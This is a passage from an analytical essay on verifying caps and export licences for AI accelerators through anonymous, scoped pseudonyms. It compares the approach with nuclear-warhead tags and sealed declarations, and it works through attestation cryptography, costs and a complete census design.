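The fourth step uses a light because the tags are portable. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) describes a state that has declared 50 warheads but keeps 60 at two sites. Suppose each site has 30 warheads and 25 tags. When the inspectors announce a visit to site A, the state could pass the inspection by driving five tags over from site B. A motion sensor inside each tag would reveal the move, so the number of tags at site A stays fixed from the start of the inspection.

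The state can still choose in advance where to be short of tags. If it had ten sites, it could give nine of them enough tags and leave one short. A single random inspection would then have a 10% chance of finding the violation, and it would take seven inspections to make discovery more likely than not.

Buddy Tags can protect an honest state too. If inspectors find ten warheads where they expected none, perhaps because of maintenance, ten valid tags show that the warheads belong to the permitted stock. A pseudonym count always reveals the total, but DeLand and colleagues suggest that with Buddy Tags two states could agree on a limit without declaring how many warheads they have or where they keep them.

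### What the prototypes showed

Jordan's team built the motion sensor first, because the rest of the tag depends on it. The sensor measures acceleration in three directions but doesn't calculate where the tag has gone. It filters out fast vibrations and slow drift, so that tapping the case has little effect but sliding it slightly sets off the alarm. It could detect ten millionths of the acceleration of gravity, which Jordan considered gentler than any movement even a state could manage. To find out whether traffic would cause false alarms, the team recorded a 27-tonne truck crossing a speed bump just over a metre away and a locomotive passing at 72 kilometres an hour. After filtering, both signals were clearly weaker than the signal from a stealthy movement of the tag.

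Sandia and Princeton University revived the project in 2015 with $150,000 (Glaser, 2021, *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*). They wanted to see how the idea would work for warheads, which are much smaller than missiles, and what modern electronics could add. Their prototype combined a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a precise motion sensor. It showed a red light if the tag had moved, a yellow light if the tag had not moved but had not yet been on for the required time, and a green light once it had stayed still long enough. *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015) specified that the tag should report a move of more than one metre and ignore one of less than 75 centimetres.

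DeLand and colleagues later called those distances somewhat arbitrary, and reviewers doubted that distance was the right measure. Someone could cheat by pushing the tag a little, turning it around and pushing it again, so that the movements seemed to cancel out. Another reviewer proposed a satellite-positioning receiver for under $20, since accuracy to within a few metres is enough if the next site is many kilometres away.

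*Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) describes the team's tests of the prototype under noisy conditions. A later version, described in *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, used a simpler computer and went through an extensive series of indoor and outdoor measurements. These projects are good evidence that a portable tag can sense its own movement, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a hostile state. In 2017, DeLand and colleagues still listed a formal vulnerability analysis and an exercise with several tags as future work.

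Reviewers also stressed that the method depends on monitoring the site between the announcement and the visit, which the project did not study. The most persistent criticism was that a state could put a fake warhead next to each tag and hide the real one elsewhere. Inspectors could seal the containers or take radiation measurements of a random sample, but either step would make the inspection more intrusive. Chip regulators have an advantage here because they can test a suspicious accelerator with a timed task.

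### Sealed lists

*Hashed declarations* are another way to check an inventory without seeing all of it. The state writes a complete list at the start but hands over only a short fingerprint of it. It can later reveal one entry at a time and prove that each was on the original list. Glaser and Philippe proposed this for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), because most states are reluctant to declare what they have.

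The fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs. With four sites, it works like this:

1. The state adds a secret random number to each site's entry and hashes the result, which gives four hashes. The random number stops others from guessing the entry and checking the guess.
2. It hashes the first two together and the last two together, and then hashes the two results. The final value is the root, which it gives to the inspectors.
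3. To open the fourth entry, it reveals the entry, the random number, the third site's hash and the combined hash of the first two sites.
4. The inspectors recalculate the root. If it matches, the entry was on the list, because nobody can find a different entry that gives the same root.

The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites. In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten's *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* described a version for North Korea. It covers the country with a grid of 151,200 points, one for every minute of latitude and longitude, and gives each point its own place in the tree. Each entry contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is none. If the United States suspected a place, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove what it had declared there. If North Korea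 had declared no site there, inspectors would visit. North Korea would therefore have good reason to make a complete list from the start.

A hashed declaration does not prevent a state from showing the same warheads at two sites. Philippe and colleagues propose that the state agree not to move anything between sites, with satellites watching for movements. Inspectors could also tag the items they have seen. A more recent proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), tracks each warhead through a chain of commitments called a "Warhead Passport" and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the state is within the limits.

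For chips, a sealed list could help with smuggling investigations, which are difficult when pseudonyms change every week. Each operator would commit to a list of its chips' serial numbers. If customs officers found a smuggled chip, the regulator could ask every operator to prove whether the chip's serial number was on its list, and would learn nothing else about the list. A dishonest operator might leave out chips it planned to resell, so the company that sold it the chips, which already knows their serial numbers, would have to check at delivery that they were all on the list.

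### From tokens to pseudonyms

| | Buddy Tag | Hashed declaration | Scoped pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prevents double counting | Tags can't change sites unnoticed during an inspection | A promise not to move items, or tags on them | Each chip has one pseudonym per scope |
| What inspectors learn | How many items are at the site they visit | The contents of the entries that the state opens | The total for the scope |
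| What happens to undeclared items | They escape unless somebody finds one without a tag | They escape unless somebody names the right place | They escape if they never answer |

Buddy Tags are scarce because the inspecting state made a fixed number of them and each can be in only one place. A pseudonym is calculated, so the issuer has to keep pseudonyms scarce by certifying only one secret per chip. In one respect, a copied key is less useful to a cheat than a copied tag. Two machines with the same key count as one, while two tags with the same mark can cover two warheads at different sites if inspectors never compare the sites.

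Counting by pseudonym also requires less coordination of timing. A tag count is valid only for the moment the inspection begins, so the tags have to stay still until the inspectors have seen them. Chips that share a scope can respond on different days and even move in between.

However, an inspector who stands in front of the weapons can see if there are too many, while a regulator that only receives signatures can't, because an extra chip might not send one. To enforce a cap, a regulator could copy arms control's ban on untagged items. The issuer would enrol only as many chips as the cap allows, and any other accelerator would be illegal. Each week, the regulator would collect the pseudonyms from every hall, then pick one hall to visit. If 1,000 pseudonyms had come from that hall and the inspectors counted 1,300 accelerators, 300 would have no valid "tag".

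In this version, the weekly report serves the same purpose as the motion sensor. If the operator had used chips in another hall to respond in place of the extra 300, it could not also use their pseudonyms in that hall's report, which would then be 300 short. The operator has to choose which hall to leave short before it knows which one the inspectors will visit.

### Where the comparison fails

Buddy Tags would not work for an export licence because the token is separate from the item, so an operator could sell a chip and keep its token. This is harmless under a cap, which only limits how many chips the operator has, but a licence requires proof that the chips are still there. The key therefore has to be inside the chip. Warheads rarely raise this problem because armed forces don't sell them on, whereas companies routinely buy, rent out, resell and scrap accelerators, often across borders.

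The number of items to count also differs. DeLand and colleagues had several thousand tags in mind. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, considered a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that would cover more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries, but a single AI developer may have over 100,000 chips. The motion sensor in the Sandia and Princeton prototype cost $8,600, so one for each of 100,000 chips would cost $860 million. If a chip sold for $25,000, the sensor alone would add 34% to its price, far more than the few percent that Fetter and Garwin thought acceptable. Using one token for each eight-chip server would reduce this to about 4%. A pseudonym needs no extra object if the chip already has a suitable security block.

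Small items are also harder to keep in place before a visit. A satellite may spot a missile leaving a base, but warheads were already harder to monitor this way. Accelerators are harder still, because a few fit in the boot of a car and data centres receive deliveries every day. Stopping all traffic for two days may be tolerable at a weapons depot, but the operator of a commercial data centre would object.

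Finally, a tank is easy to recognize even without a tag, and civilians have no use for one. Fetter and Garwin found limits on soldiers harder to verify, because an armed man without a tag might be a police officer. They warned that tags can't make up for a vague definition. Accelerators are mostly civilian goods, and some graphics cards for video games can do much of the same work. An unenrolled chip proves a violation only if the rules state exactly which chips must be enrolled.

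## Could today's AI accelerators do this, and at what cost?

To take part in a pseudonym count, a chip needs a secret key, a certificate for that key, and a command that turns the key and a scope into a pseudonym. Nvidia's current accelerators have the key and the certificate, but the company's documents describe no such command. A regulator could ask Nvidia to add one, use other hardware to produce the pseudonyms, or build pseudonyms on top of the attestations the chips already produce.

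### What the chips sign with

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the two generations before its newest, each have a key fused into the silicon. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the chip's identity rests on this key and that the chip runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for collecting performance data from GPUs, describes the H100's certificates as using 384-bit elliptic-curve keys. Nvidia's newer switches and network cards follow the same pattern, and Nvidia lists their signature algorithm as ECDSA on the curve P-384. ECDSA, which also protects many websites, has no anonymous mode.

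After checking a GPU's report, the verification software turns the result into a list of claims. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines three versions of this list, all of which include an identifier for the individual GPU and none of which includes a scope or a pseudonym. Removing the identifier would not be enough to keep a GPU anonymous, because the claims also give the exact driver and firmware versions. The newest version can also include the physical links between a GPU and the switches around it. Details like these would split a fleet into small classes that a regulator could recognise every week.

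The newer chips don't change this. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process and the claims as identical to Hopper's, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises attestation on the even newer Rubin chips without mentioning anonymity.

Mass-market processors have supported anonymous attestation before. Intel began shipping Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), its variant of DAA, in 2008, and said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys. Programs in SGX, a protected area of Intel's processors, used these keys to attest through a server that Intel ran. A customer who chose linkable signatures would see the same pseudonym each time a given processor signed, which is very close to a per-verifier scope. Intel closed the server in April 2025 and moved its customers to ordinary ECDSA certificates, which a data centre can check without contacting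 Intel. An operator that checks only its own machines gains nothing from anonymity, so commercial demand for it may be weak, and a regulator would probably have to create that demand.

### Why hiding the certificate is not enough

The host server could keep the certificate secret and send the regulator a zero-knowledge proof instead. The proof would show that the server holds a certificate signed by Nvidia and that the certified key has signed the regulator's nonce. This would establish that a genuine chip answered, but the regulator couldn't tell if one chip answered twice. To reveal duplicates, each answer also needs a tag that stays the same for each chip within a scope.

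A tag made by hashing the chip's public key with the scope string would reveal which chip made it, for the same reason a hashed serial number would. Nvidia signed every chip's certificate, so it can hash every public key with this week's string and look up the tag. Nvidia also runs a public web service that supplies certificates for attestation. If these include the certificates of individual chips, anyone could match tags to chips in the same way.

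Another idea is to have the chip sign the scope string and use a hash of the signature as the tag. Only the chip can produce the signature, so a list of public keys doesn't help an outsider. The trouble is that ECDSA produces a different signature each time. The signer picks a random number *k* and raises the public base to that power, which gives the first half of the signature, *a*. The second half is

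*b* = (*m* + *a·f*)/*k*,

where *m* is the hash of the message and *f* is the secret key. In the toy group, suppose that *m* is 6 and *f* is 3. With *k* = 5, the power 4^5 leaves 12, which reduces to *a* = 1 modulo 11, and *b* is 9/5, or 4. With *k* = 2, the signature is (5, 5). Both are valid signatures on the same message, so one chip that signed "Regulator A, week 1" a thousand times could show a thousand tags.

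A widely used rule, RFC 6979, removes the randomness by calculating *k* from the secret key and the message. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) relies on this rule in a system that lets people prove anonymously that they hold an official digital certificate. But a verifier can't check whether the signer followed the rule without the secret key, as *ERC-7524*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, points out. Honest firmware would follow the rule, so an intact chip might still count once. A thief with a copied key could choose a new *k* every time and produce unlimited tags, whereas a copied DAA key adds at most one.

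Current GPUs would not repeat their signatures. They report measurements through a protocol called SPDM, in which the device adds its own random number before it signs.

### Deriving the tag from the secret key

The Ethereum proposal standardises a scheme that Gupta and Gurkan published in 2022 under the name PLUME. It gives an existing elliptic-curve key a second kind of signature, part of which is always the same for a given message. That part is

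tag = (hash of the scope string and the public key)^*f*,

where the hash is an element of the group. This is nearly the DAA pseudonym *N = B^f*, except that each chip has its own base. In the toy group, the chip with the secret 3 has the public key 4^3 = 18. Suppose the string for week 1 and the number 18 hash to the base 9:

1. The chip computes the tag 9^3, which leaves 16.
2. It picks a random *r* = 5 and computes 4^5 = 12 and 9^5 = 8.
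3. It hashes these values with the bases, the public key and the tag to get a challenge, here *c* = 4.
4. It returns *s* = *r* + *c·f* = 5 + 12 = 17, which reduces to 6 modulo 11.
5. Anyone who knows the public key can check that 4^6 equals 12 · 18^4 (both leave 2), and that 9^6 equals 8 · 16^4 (both leave 3).

The same *s* fits both equations only if the public key and the tag contain the same secret. The host then hides the public key and proves in zero knowledge that both equations hold for some public key with a valid certificate. The regulator sees the tag 16 without learning that it belongs to the public key 18.

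Giving each chip its own base makes the proof longer. In DAA, the regulator checks the base by hashing the scope string. It can't do that here because the hash includes the hidden public key, so the zero-knowledge proof has to cover the hashing too. Hashing is among the slowest things to prove, which is why Ethereum's proposal includes a variant that moves a different hash, the one that produces the challenge, out of the proof.

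The chip would need one new command, which takes a scope string and returns the tag and the other values. The secret would stay in the chip and the host could construct the long proof, so Nvidia wouldn't have to put a whole proof system into its firmware. The firmware should hash the string itself instead of accepting a base from the host, for the same reasons that the TPM 2.0 commands had to be repaired. Nvidia would also have to adapt the scheme, because the proposal specifies it only for secp256k1, the curve Ethereum uses.

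The tag should also come from a key that survives firmware updates. Nvidia's claims include a check that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the attestation report. In a common design for such certificates, the chip derives its signing key from its firmware, so an update gives it a new key. If Nvidia's chips work this way, a chip updated midweek would have two tags that week.

PLUME has a published security proof. At the time of the proposal, however, its implementations had gone through only one internal audit.

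### Five places for the function

Nvidia's firmware is only one possible place to compute pseudonyms. The alternatives differ in how soon operators could use them and in who could cheat.

| Place | Who could falsify the count | What operators would need | Who could track chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | The chipmaker | A firmware update | The chipmaker, if it kept copies of the keys |
| The host's TPM | The operator, by removing accelerators from the server | New software | The TPM's maker, if it kept copies of the keys |
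| A guarantee processor | Nobody alone, if all sides can inspect design and production | New hardware | Nobody alone, on the same condition |
| A privacy authority | The authority and the chipmaker | New software | The authority sees which chips collect tokens and when |
| A proof over existing certificates | The chipmaker and whoever registers the chips | New software | Neither of them, though both know which chips exist |

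A firmware update would add anonymous counting to accelerators that operators already own, if their security blocks can do the calculation. But only Nvidia can make that update, because the chips reject firmware from anyone else. A foreign state would have to trust Nvidia, a US company, not to hide a serial number in the "random" parts of a chip's answers, and not to have kept the keys fused into the chips.

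Using the host's TPM avoids that dependence, and TPM 2.0 already has commands for DAA. But the TPM is on the server's main board and has no information about the accelerators. An operator could remove eight GPUs from a server and sell them, and the TPM would still sign as before. The host could forward the GPUs' own attestations along with the TPM's signature, but these would reveal the serial numbers that the TPM was supposed to hide.

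*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing an additional processor between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This *guarantee processor* would have an open-source design, so rival states could inspect it. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the keys, including the one that signs claims. That would make it much harder for an owner to copy a chip's keys before selling the chip. If several accelerators shared one enclosure and guarantee processor, as the paper allows, each claim would have to state how many there were.

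The guarantee processor could also disable chips that don't answer the census, which no signature scheme can do. Petrie and colleagues describe rules under which a chip stops working unless it holds a current licence or installs a firmware update, for example every three months. If a chip could renew its licence only by answering the census, an operator under a cap could no longer hide 300 working chips by keeping them silent. The total would then be an upper bound on the number of usable chips as well as a lower bound, at least for chips with the new hardware.

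The obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. Nobody has published how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

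A *privacy authority* could start much sooner. It would receive each chip's ordinary attestation, check that the chip had not already submitted one that week, and sign one token for it. The regulator would count the tokens. Intel's Trust Authority service already receives attestation evidence from Nvidia GPUs, but it doesn't issue tokens of this kind.

The authority doesn't have to know which token it gave to which chip, because it can sign without seeing the token. Suppose it works modulo 55 and signs a number by raising it to the power 27, while anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3:

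1. The host picks the token 2 and a random mask, 3. It sends 2 · 3^3 = 54.
2. The authority signs 54 by raising it to the power 27, which again leaves 54.
3. The host divides by the mask and gets 18.
4. The regulator receives the token 2 with the signature 18, and checks that 18^3 = 5,832 leaves 2.

The authority saw only 54, so it can't recognise the 2. It also can't read a date inside a hidden token, so it would need a new signing key each week. It would still build the weekly register of chips that the scheme is meant to avoid, and it could create tokens for chips that don't exist. The go-between that DAA replaced had much the same power.

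With a zero-knowledge proof over existing certificates, no one would hold that weekly register. Bak's system shows that the basic step is possible. Its proof covers the chain of certificates, their dates, a signature by the user's key and the list of revoked certificates, and the user's secret key never enters the proof software. A reliable tag is still missing. If Nvidia added the PLUME command, the chip could produce the tag. Otherwise, each chip can register once, under its real identity, a commitment to a random number from which its host will later calculate pseudonyms. The Ethereum proposal mentions such a sign-up phase as an alternative to PLUME.

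### Penrose and the problem of repeat contributions

McDougall and colleagues want chip designers to learn how customers use GPUs without learning what any particular customer runs. A regulator's aim is different, but the researchers' system shows how a very large fleet could send anonymous reports.

Software on each GPU's host takes occasional performance measurements and sorts them into a 128-bin histogram. It encrypts each bin under the chip designer's public key and sends the result to a separate aggregation server. Paillier encryption lets the server add numbers it can't read, because multiplying two encrypted values gives an encryption of their sum. The designer receives only the encrypted totals and decrypts them. The host opens a new connection through the anonymising network Tor for each histogram, so the aggregation server can't tell which histograms came from the same GPU.

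McDougall and colleagues tested the system on 32 GPUs with 154 applications and simulated a fleet of 100,000, which covered more than 99% of the applications within eight hours, with an average slowdown of 0.045%. An operator could therefore collect this kind of data without anyone noticing the load. The test is much weaker evidence about dishonest participants, because the privacy model assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that users could send false data and treat anonymous attestation as a possible addition.

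Penrose does nothing to prevent repeat contributions. It sends each histogram over a new Tor connection, which hides repeats by design, so one GPU could send a thousand histograms and look like a thousand GPUs. This may be tolerable for performance statistics, where heavy users should count for more, but it means Penrose can't be used to count distinct GPUs.

Scoped pseudonyms would fix this with little loss of privacy. A client sends about one histogram every 3,000 seconds, or 28.8 a day. Each histogram could carry a pseudonym whose scope combines the date and a counter from 1 to 29. The server could then limit each GPU to 29 histograms a day by rejecting repeated pseudonyms, but it still couldn't link a GPU's histograms to one another.

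Penrose also has a weakness that would affect a chip count. Each message includes a hash that identifies the application, so if only one company runs an application, its messages from that application all show the same rare hash. McDougall and colleagues accept this because the hash doesn't reveal the company's name. But a regulator that already knew the company's software could often work out the name.

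### The load of a million chips

If one million chips each answer once during a three-day window every week, the regulator receives about four answers a second on average during that window. Catarineu and colleagues' collector needed 6.8 milliseconds to check one DAA signature, so a single processor core could check all one million signatures in just under two hours. If every operator waited until the last ten minutes, about 1,700 answers would arrive each second, and 12 cores could keep up.

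The 100,000 GPUs simulated in Penrose would send about 20 million histograms a week, 20 times as many messages as the census. McDougall and colleagues calculate that one rented server could handle them for $5,519 a year, or about six cents per GPU.

The size of the answers depends on how long the operator wants its privacy to last.

| Contents of each answer | Size | One million answers |
|---|---|---|
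| An ECDSA signature on P-384, which identifies the chip | 96 bytes | 96 megabytes |
| A BBS proof with one secret, and its pseudonym | 384 bytes | 384 megabytes |
| A BBS proof with 261 secrets, for five years of lasting unlinkability | 8,704 bytes | 8.7 gigabytes |
| A proof of 100 kilobytes, an illustrative size for a quantum-resistant scheme | 100 kilobytes | 100 gigabytes |

Even the data in the last row would fill only a small part of one modern hard disk each week, or about five terabytes a year. Storing the measurements that go with each signature would increase the figure in every row.

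The chip itself also has little work to do. Even a slow TPM, assumed to take one second per signature, would be busy for only one second a week.

Proofs over existing certificates take more work. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) reports a proof about one ECDSA signature in 60 milliseconds, and a complete proof for a digital identity document in about 1.2 seconds on a phone. Those figures are for P-256, a smaller curve than the one Nvidia uses. If a proof for an accelerator took ten times as long as the one for the identity document, a server with eight accelerators would need about a minute and a half of computing a week. Bak's more general method runs an ordinary program inside a proof system. Checking one P-256 certificate this way takes 11.8 million processor cycles, and proving each cycle takes far more computation than executing it.

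Revocation could become the largest part of the computation. If every chip must prove that its key is not one of 1,000 revoked keys, a million chips produce a billion small proofs a week. Checking them would take one core more than 11 days, assuming a millisecond per proof. The regulator would need a dozen or so cores, or a scheme in which one short proof covers the whole list.

Computing is therefore a minor expense. The larger costs are likely to be engineers to write and audit the firmware, secure storage for the issuer's keys, and inspectors to visit a sample of chips.

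### When the signatures have to change

ECDSA is as vulnerable to quantum computers as DAA and BBS are, and tags made from existing keys are the most vulnerable. The certificates contain the public keys, so an attacker with a quantum computer and the certificate list could calculate every chip's secret, and then every tag the chip has produced.

The polynomial of secrets in the BBS draft can't fix this, because PLUME uses the one secret that the certificate already exposes. Ethereum's proposal acknowledges the weakness and estimates that such computers are decades away, much later than Patton's forecast of 2029.

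Cryptographers have designed versions of DAA and EPID that should withstand quantum computers. Some rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions where certain short distances are hard to find. Others rely only on hash functions. Both kinds generally produce much longer signatures than today's schemes and have been used far less in real hardware.

A census could also use a simpler method based on hash functions. A host picks a random number ρ, registers a hash of it, and later uses a hash of ρ and the scope string as its pseudonym. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer can't recover a long random number from a good hash, so old answers would stay unlinkable as long as the accompanying proofs revealed nothing about ρ.

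### From factory to published total

One complete design combines this hash with the attestations that accelerators already produce. It requires no new firmware or hardware, but it needs a *registration body*, which two rival states could run together, and a proof program for P-384 signatures, which somebody would have to write and test.

1. *Factory.* The chipmaker certifies each chip's key as it does now. It also reports to an auditor how many chips it has made.
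2. *Registration.* When a chip arrives, the operator's server picks a random ρ and sends its hash, *C*, to the registration body with an ordinary attestation. The body checks the attestation and confirms that it has never seen this chip or this *C* before. It then hashes *C* and the chip's public key together and adds the result to a Merkle tree. A tree with 20 levels has room for 1,048,576 chips.
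3. *Announcement.* At the start of the week, the regulator publishes the scope string, a nonce and a list of approved firmware. The registration body publishes the root of the tree and the number of registered chips. A chip registered on Wednesday waits for next week's tree.
4. *Answer.* The server asks the chip to attest with the new nonce and computes the pseudonym as the hash of ρ and the scope string. It then proves in zero knowledge that a key in the tree signed the report, that the reported firmware is on the list, and that the pseudonym comes from the ρ registered with that key.
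5. *Delivery.* The operator shuffles its answers and sends them in one batch.
6. *Count.* The regulator checks the proofs and removes repeated pseudonyms.
7. *Inspection.* Inspectors pick a few pseudonyms at random and ask to see the chips behind them. They also compare the number of accelerators in a hall with the number that the operator reported there.
8. *Publication.* The regulator publishes the total and a combined list of all operators' pseudonyms, with the proofs. Anyone can recount them, and each operator can check that its own are there.

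If 980 of an operator's 1,000 registered chips answer, and five of them restart and answer again, the regulator receives 985 valid answers but counts 980 chips.

Although the server holds ρ, the operator can't invent an answer, because every answer also needs a new signature from the chip. If the operator sells a chip, it can no longer use that chip's ρ unless it has copied the chip's key. The operator can't give one chip a second ρ, because the body accepts only one per chip. It also can't give two chips the same ρ to make them look like one, because the body would see the same *C* twice. If a firmware update changes the chip's signing key, the body replaces the old entry with one that combines the new key and the same *C*, and the pseudonym stays the same.

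The registration body has to know which certificates belong to the same chip, and it learns how many chips each operator has registered and when. It can't compute pseudonyms from *C*, but it could add false entries if it also had certified keys to go with them. The safeguards against a dishonest issuer (production figures and a second state's approval) apply here too.

This design puts more trust in the operator's own server than DAA inside the chip does. An intruder who stole ρ could recognise the chip in every past and future week, but couldn't answer in its place. Most operators would probably accept that risk, since their servers already hold more valuable secrets.

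### The chip that doesn't answer

Advocates of a registry with serial numbers object that an anonymous count doesn't show which chips are missing. If 960 chips respond where there should be 1,000, the regulator knows that 40 are missing but has no serial numbers to send to customs officers or repair shops. It also can't tell when each missing chip last responded or whether all 40 came from the same delivery. They argue that a registry would provide this information on the day of the count, before the chips had travelled far.

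Defenders can reply that a registry doesn't find a missing chip either. With a registry, the regulator knows which chip to look for, but can't tell where a smuggled chip has gone if it never contacts the regulator again. Once somebody finds the chip, the registration body's records show which operator registered it, so investigators can trace it to its last lawful owner, although they don't have its weekly history.

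The regulator can also require disclosure only when chips are missing. A licence could require an operator that is 40 chips short to name the missing chips. To check the names, the regulator holds a second count in which each remaining chip also proves that its key is not among the 40. An honest operator again shows 960 pseudonyms and reveals nothing about those chips. An operator that wanted to protect its buyers might name 40 chips it still had. Those chips could no longer take part, so the second count would come to 920.

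The regulator can also use these records to detect replaced chips, which it can't do from weekly totals alone. If an operator smuggles out 300 of its 1,000 chips and buys 300 others, it has to register the new ones before they can answer. The registration body then lists 1,300 chips for an operator that shows only 1,000, and the regulator can ask about the other 300. This fails if the replacements come from another operator that hides the transfer, or if the operator claims to have scrapped the old chips and nobody asks to see them.

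These replies work best against an operator that wants to keep its licence. The registry is better for prosecuting smugglers, because a shell company that has already shipped its chips abroad won't name anything or join a second count. The regulator could still ask the registration body for the company's list of chips, preferably with a court's approval, but it would have lost some days by then.

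Rival states are unlikely to give each other such a registry. Even the anonymous design needs a list of certificates at registration, and a state may find that list too revealing. The two sides could keep it sealed, as with a hashed declaration, and open individual entries only when someone finds a chip where it should not be.
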